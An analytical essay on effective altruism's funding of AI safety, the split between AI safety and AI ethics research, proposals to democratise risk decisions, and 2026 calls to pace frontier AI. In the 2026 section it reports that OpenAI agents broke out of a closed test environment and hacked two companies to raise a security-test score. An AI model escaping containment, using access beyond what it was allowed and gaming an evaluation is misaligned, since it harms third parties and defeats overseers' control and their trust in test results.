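*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three studies that began separately. One was about neglected tropical diseases (55 interviews) and another was about cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells (76 interviews). The third used 46 interviews with people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism, held between 2016 and 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. The researchers did 40 more interviews for the joint paper, including 15 on AI safety.

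Effective altruists usually rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In its exact form, the method multiplies three ratios:

(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The method therefore estimates expected value in parts, and an enormously important cause can come first even if nobody is sure how to make progress on it.

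Taillandier and colleagues found that effective altruists justify spending on AI safety mainly by the possible "high reward", not by the tractability of the problem. One graduate student in computer science at first rejected the movement's arguments about AI because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which led him to give more weight to the welfare of future people. The longtermist premise about the value of future lives influenced him more than any new fact about machines. His case supports critics who say that a contested moral theory steers talented people into the field, though one student's experience can't show how common this is.

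Other interviewees seem to trust formulas much less. One donor still gives mostly to malaria and deworming charities, but accepts that they don't have the highest expected value. The donor said that big expected values on a longtermist view are "kind of like magic numbers". Animal Charity Evaluators had given New Harvest, a cultured meat charity, a good rating even though it described its own cost-effectiveness estimate for the charity as too speculative. When the Good Food Institute predicted that cultured meat might be competitive in about a decade, the evaluators thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic, a range too wide to decide much by itself.

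The interviews also suggest that "technocracy" is an imprecise word here, because effective altruists often contest the judgement of established experts. Health officials had coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" to set certain illnesses apart from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which got most of the money. In a 2015 calculation, Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, grouped them all together. He reasoned that the big three were short of money too. Dalton had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases. People with a general method have more say in such decisions than specialists do, and some specialists resent it. A person who had lost confidence in EA's role in cultured meat complained of "people sitting in a room and deciding unilaterally" how to spend money in a field they didn't know.

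Taillandier and colleagues see two conflicting ideals of philanthropy within effective altruism. In one, any donor with good judgement can spot a breakthrough that the authorities have missed, much as a venture capitalist backs an unlikely company. In the other, experts direct money towards steady, measurable progress. The charge of technocracy fits the second ideal well, but critics of the first should worry more about rich people's confidence in their own hunches than about excessive calculation.

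### Karnofsky changes his mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, had the most consequential hunch. In 2011 he declined to recommend Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although he already agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk. He wrote that he knew too little about AI for his own intuitions to matter much, and that few of the people who should know more than he did endorsed the institute.

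In 2015 Open Philanthropy reversed its view of MIRI and AI safety after what it called a "shallow investigation", which consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had publicly warned of global catastrophes. Karnofsky said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had led him to think that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. He hoped to recognise the next such cause faster.

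A critic will notice that the standard changed. In 2011 MIRI's lack of expert support counted against it, but a few years later the lack of experts became a reason to rely on the people who had been worried all along. Talking mainly to people who were already worried was also a poor way to find out whether the worry was justified. In Karnofsky's defence, many leading AI researchers had signed the open letter, so expert opinion had shifted. He also published his reasons and admitted a mistake, which heads of foundations rarely do.

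Karnofsky did not reach his new position by calculation. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had concluded that neither surveys of experts nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs in AI. Karnofsky called the foundation's approach "hits-based giving". If it makes twenty equal grants and one does a hundred times as much good as its cost, the twenty together return five times their cost, even if the other nineteen achieve nothing. This is an expected-value argument for taking risks, but the funder must still judge which risks to take. That judgement is hard to check, because a funder who expects nineteen grants in twenty to fail learns little from any one failure, and may never find out whether grants to prevent extinction worked. In global health, by contrast, GiveWell dropped the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative from its top charities in 2022, years after new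 evidence had raised doubts about deworming.

Open Philanthropy also has a policy of "worldview diversification", which means it divides its budget among causes that do well on different moral and empirical assumptions instead of putting all its money where the expected value looks highest. A strict maximiser who accepted Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate would give nothing to malaria charities, but Open Philanthropy has kept funding them. Crary's objection to impartial calculation therefore fits the movement's philosophy better than its largest funder's practice. The objection that a few people hold too much power applies just as strongly to a funder who relies on judgement, and perhaps more so, because outsiders can check a calculation more easily than a judgement.

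### Who can object to a grant

Taillandier and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023, including $30 million for OpenAI, $14 million for MIRI and $211 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The Berkeley figure is almost certainly a mistake. It would leave only about $15 million for all other recipients over eight years, and the main grants that Open Philanthropy announced for the centre, in 2016 and 2021, came to about $17 million. The overall total is more plausible. A position paper by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, puts the foundation's spending on AI alignment research at $336 million.

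The grant to OpenAI shows that disclosure lets outsiders judge a foundation without giving them any means of acting on that judgement. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 came with a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of OpenAI's researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic with several colleagues, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Anyone could read about these connections, and critics did, but no voter, grant applicant or member of the public could have stopped the grant.

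In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich makes a serious argument for leaving foundations this free. Because they answer to neither voters nor customers, they can back long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid. Pandemic preparedness before 2020 is one example. But Reich thinks foundations should offer the results of their experiments to democratic governments, which decide whether to adopt them. A malaria foundation can do this because a health ministry can review the results and decline to adopt them. A grant, however, can help an AI company grow before the public has a comparable chance to refuse.

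### A community and its neighbour

Money also shapes who counts as an expert. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four areas where its members form their views: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models to make them safer, and then realises that the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments.

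Most disciplines train their recruits in a similar way, and attending the same conferences doesn't make climate scientists wrong. But agreement within a field becomes a problem when people cite it as evidence. If people join because they already think the danger is great, a survey of members will find that most of them think so, whether or not they are right. Prize competitions are an attempt to deal with this problem, but they also show it. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own probabilities about AI. This was an unusually large sum to offer for criticism, but the critics had to persuade judges the fund had chosen.

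Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give some of the history behind the complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They compare the field with the climate and animal welfare movements, which presented their causes as social problems early on and built mass support. Philanthropists and researchers concerned about extreme AI risks treated their cause as a technical problem, and it remained a project of elites. Habermas would recognise the difference, although part of it comes from the subject, since people can see a flood or a caged hen but a misaligned superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

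Researchers in AI ethics, who study discrimination, surveillance and other harms AI causes now, mostly belong to a different community from AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller measured this split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped which authors had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same community.

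That figure exaggerates the isolation. It matches their separate figures for safety and ethics researchers only if the calculation leaves out everyone whose papers touched on both subjects, and those people make up 51% of the authors with at least two papers. The remaining authors do favour partners in their own field, since only about half their collaborations would have stayed within it if they had chosen partners without regard to field. Other measures show a smaller gap. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

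They mention two arguments that keep the groups apart. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Safety researchers say that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to carry out. Co-authorship data can't test either argument, but *Whose Safety?* has numbers that are relevant to the first.

For that paper, Silva and Serena Oduro had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of a total that nearly tripled, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year. In published research, at least, safety grew without displacing ethics. The figures don't cover grants, newspaper space or ministers' time, where the competition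 may be harsher.

Silva and Oduro's findings about content support the critics more. Of 2,182 safety papers, 246 (about 11%) mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only eight mention race, and none name Black communities. About 94% rely on automated measurements, and about 1% study people. Some of this follows from the definitions, since Silva and Oduro classed social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They admit this and add a check that doesn't depend on the classes. Of 254 papers about race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

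In the same count, most safety papers are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, which undermines a common picture of safety researchers as obsessed with the apocalypse. However, the count excludes company reports, where companies publish much of their testing for dangerous capabilities.

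The division matters most in company policy. AI companies publish frameworks that list the results that would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks focus on loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. Under most of them, a model that systematically disadvantaged Black tenants would not cross any threshold. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review it, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

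Expected-value reasoning does not force AI companies to leave discrimination out of their frameworks. The companies chose which outcomes to include, and tenants had no part in the choice. A company could reply that anti-discrimination law already covers landlords, while no comparable body of law covers loss of control over AI, so its framework fills a gap. That is reasonable where courts can enforce the law, but a tenant has to discover the discrimination and sue after the harm is done, whereas a threshold in a company's framework can stop a release beforehand.

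### Proposals to democratise the field

Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024) centres on this lack of participation, a complaint they first circulated in 2021. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They argue that few people hold all three views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians are a minority of those. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

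Cremer and Kemp concede that unpopular views may be true. They argue that it is dangerous to let a small group act on such views for everybody while philosophers still disagree. They also warn of "response risk", the chance that an attempt to prevent one catastrophe will cause another. The atomic bomb is the best-known example. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support nuclear research because they feared a German bomb. The United States went on to develop atomic bombs and used two of them, although Germany never built one.

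They propose four main remedies:

- Researchers should state the moral and factual assumptions behind their risk estimates.
- They should learn from fields with more experience of complex dangers, such as disaster studies and climate science.
- The field should recruit people with different values and methods, and keep the study of how extinction might happen separate from the question of how bad it would be.
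- Citizens should deliberate about which risks are worth taking, so that experts don't settle it alone.

When the paper came out in 2021, Cremer went further in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling for the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and give ordinary members some control over grants. Cremer also reported that some early readers had said the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that no dominant techno-utopian approach existed. According to Cremer, some of the same people then tried to stop publication for fear of offending funders. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, it is strong evidence against their claim that the community welcomed criticism.

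Their other reply is stronger. Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes doesn't rely on any of the three views, and neither does the argument that trained machines may pursue unintended goals. Someone who holds only those positions isn't a techno-utopian. But the fourth remedy doesn't depend on the diagnosis. A government that uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis also has to decide how much risk people should bear, and its citizens have just as strong a claim to be consulted.

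Longtermists can object that future people can't take part in a citizens' assembly, so a more democratic process may favour the living at their expense. Every democracy has this problem, and replacing voters with philosophers doesn't solve it, because philosophers also have to guess what future people would want. Living people may also be more cautious about AI than the experts. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of American voters wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. Democratising AI policy might therefore produce tighter limits than the safety field's donors would choose.

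An assembly could separate the factual questions in a decision from the moral ones. Engineers would estimate how likely a system is to escape control, and doctors would estimate how many patients a delay would harm. The members would decide whether those patients' lives justify exposing everyone else to the danger, and whether anyone may make that trade at all. Companies have consulted the public on smaller matters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for how a chatbot should behave, but the participants had no say in how fast the company should build the next one.

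### The calls to slow down in 2026

In a talk in Delft in April, Crary described AI leaders as unqualified enthusiasts who used longtermism as moral cover for their race to build AI. A few months later, how fast to build it became the main question in AI politics. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

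A week later employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said in a statement that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

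In September Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace of AI development by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. In November he turned these ideas into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give the evaluators access. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still opposes a pause, because he thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that it can be safe, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

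Critics on opposite sides of the regulation debate attacked the plans. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every one of the September proposals benefits Anthropic. He predicts that evaluators who have a desk at the company and earn a fifth of what its employees earn would eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved Enron's books. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Karpf would respond to capture with stricter rules written by other people, while Sacks has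 long argued that the industry needs fewer rules, so showing that a proposal suits Anthropic doesn't tell a legislator which of them to follow.

### What each reading predicts

These events allow a partial test of Crary's claim, if the rival explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What companies should do if it is right | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is moral cover | Warn about the future but avoid costs and binding rules now | The letter concerns slowing down only if it becomes necessary | Amodei asks for laws that could stop his own company's training |
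| Safety is a route to capture | Seek rules they already meet and that burden others | Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators before proposing a law to require them | Speed limits would bind the leading companies most |
| Companies are afraid but caught in a race | Keep building, while asking for limits on everyone | Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September plan | Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible |

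Altman and Musk's favourable response counts against the view that the plan simply gives Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. It is compatible with a broader kind of capture, in which the leading companies together keep newcomers out. We can infer very little from the fact that these companies keep building, because a frightened company in a prisoner's dilemma and a cynical company would both do so.

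A disadvantage that a company bears alone is better evidence. Anthropic's delay is an example, though it was short. The legislation would be a greater burden if it passed. It also partly addresses Karpf's point that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them. A law could require AI companies to admit evaluators, but it would still have to specify who pays them and who can dismiss them.

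The part of Crary's claim about longtermism is weak. In the November essay, Amodei bases his argument on disease, poverty, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, all of which matter to people now alive, so even if the argument is moral cover, it doesn't depend on 10¹⁶ future lives. He also rejects the idea of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build it.

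A broader version of the claim, about concern for safety in general, has much better support. Anthropic's founders probably couldn't have defended starting the company without appealing to safety. Amodei writes that he and his colleagues started it on the theory that the overall risk from AI would be lower if the company existed than if it didn't, and that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Open Philanthropy also paid $30 million to OpenAI in the name of safety, and Campos and Schiff describe how Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

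Like MacAskill in his career advice, Amodei bases his theory on a comparison of what happens with and without a particular choice. The comparison may be correct, but nobody can observe the world in which Anthropic was never founded, and Amodei has a great deal to gain from one of the answers. That is a reason to have people with no stake in the company check his estimate, whether or not the founders are sincere.

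The explanations will be easier to tell apart when Congress votes on a binding rule. A company that uses safety as moral cover should find reasons to oppose it, and one that seeks capture should support it only with exemptions that suit its products. A company that really fears losing control of its models should support the rule even after falling behind, when it would protect someone else's lead. Legislators could make the test harder by including liability for discrimination and other present harm, which none of Amodei's five principles covers. Companies seeking capture or moral cover would resist that addition, while a company that is really afraid would have little reason to let the rest of the bill fail over it.
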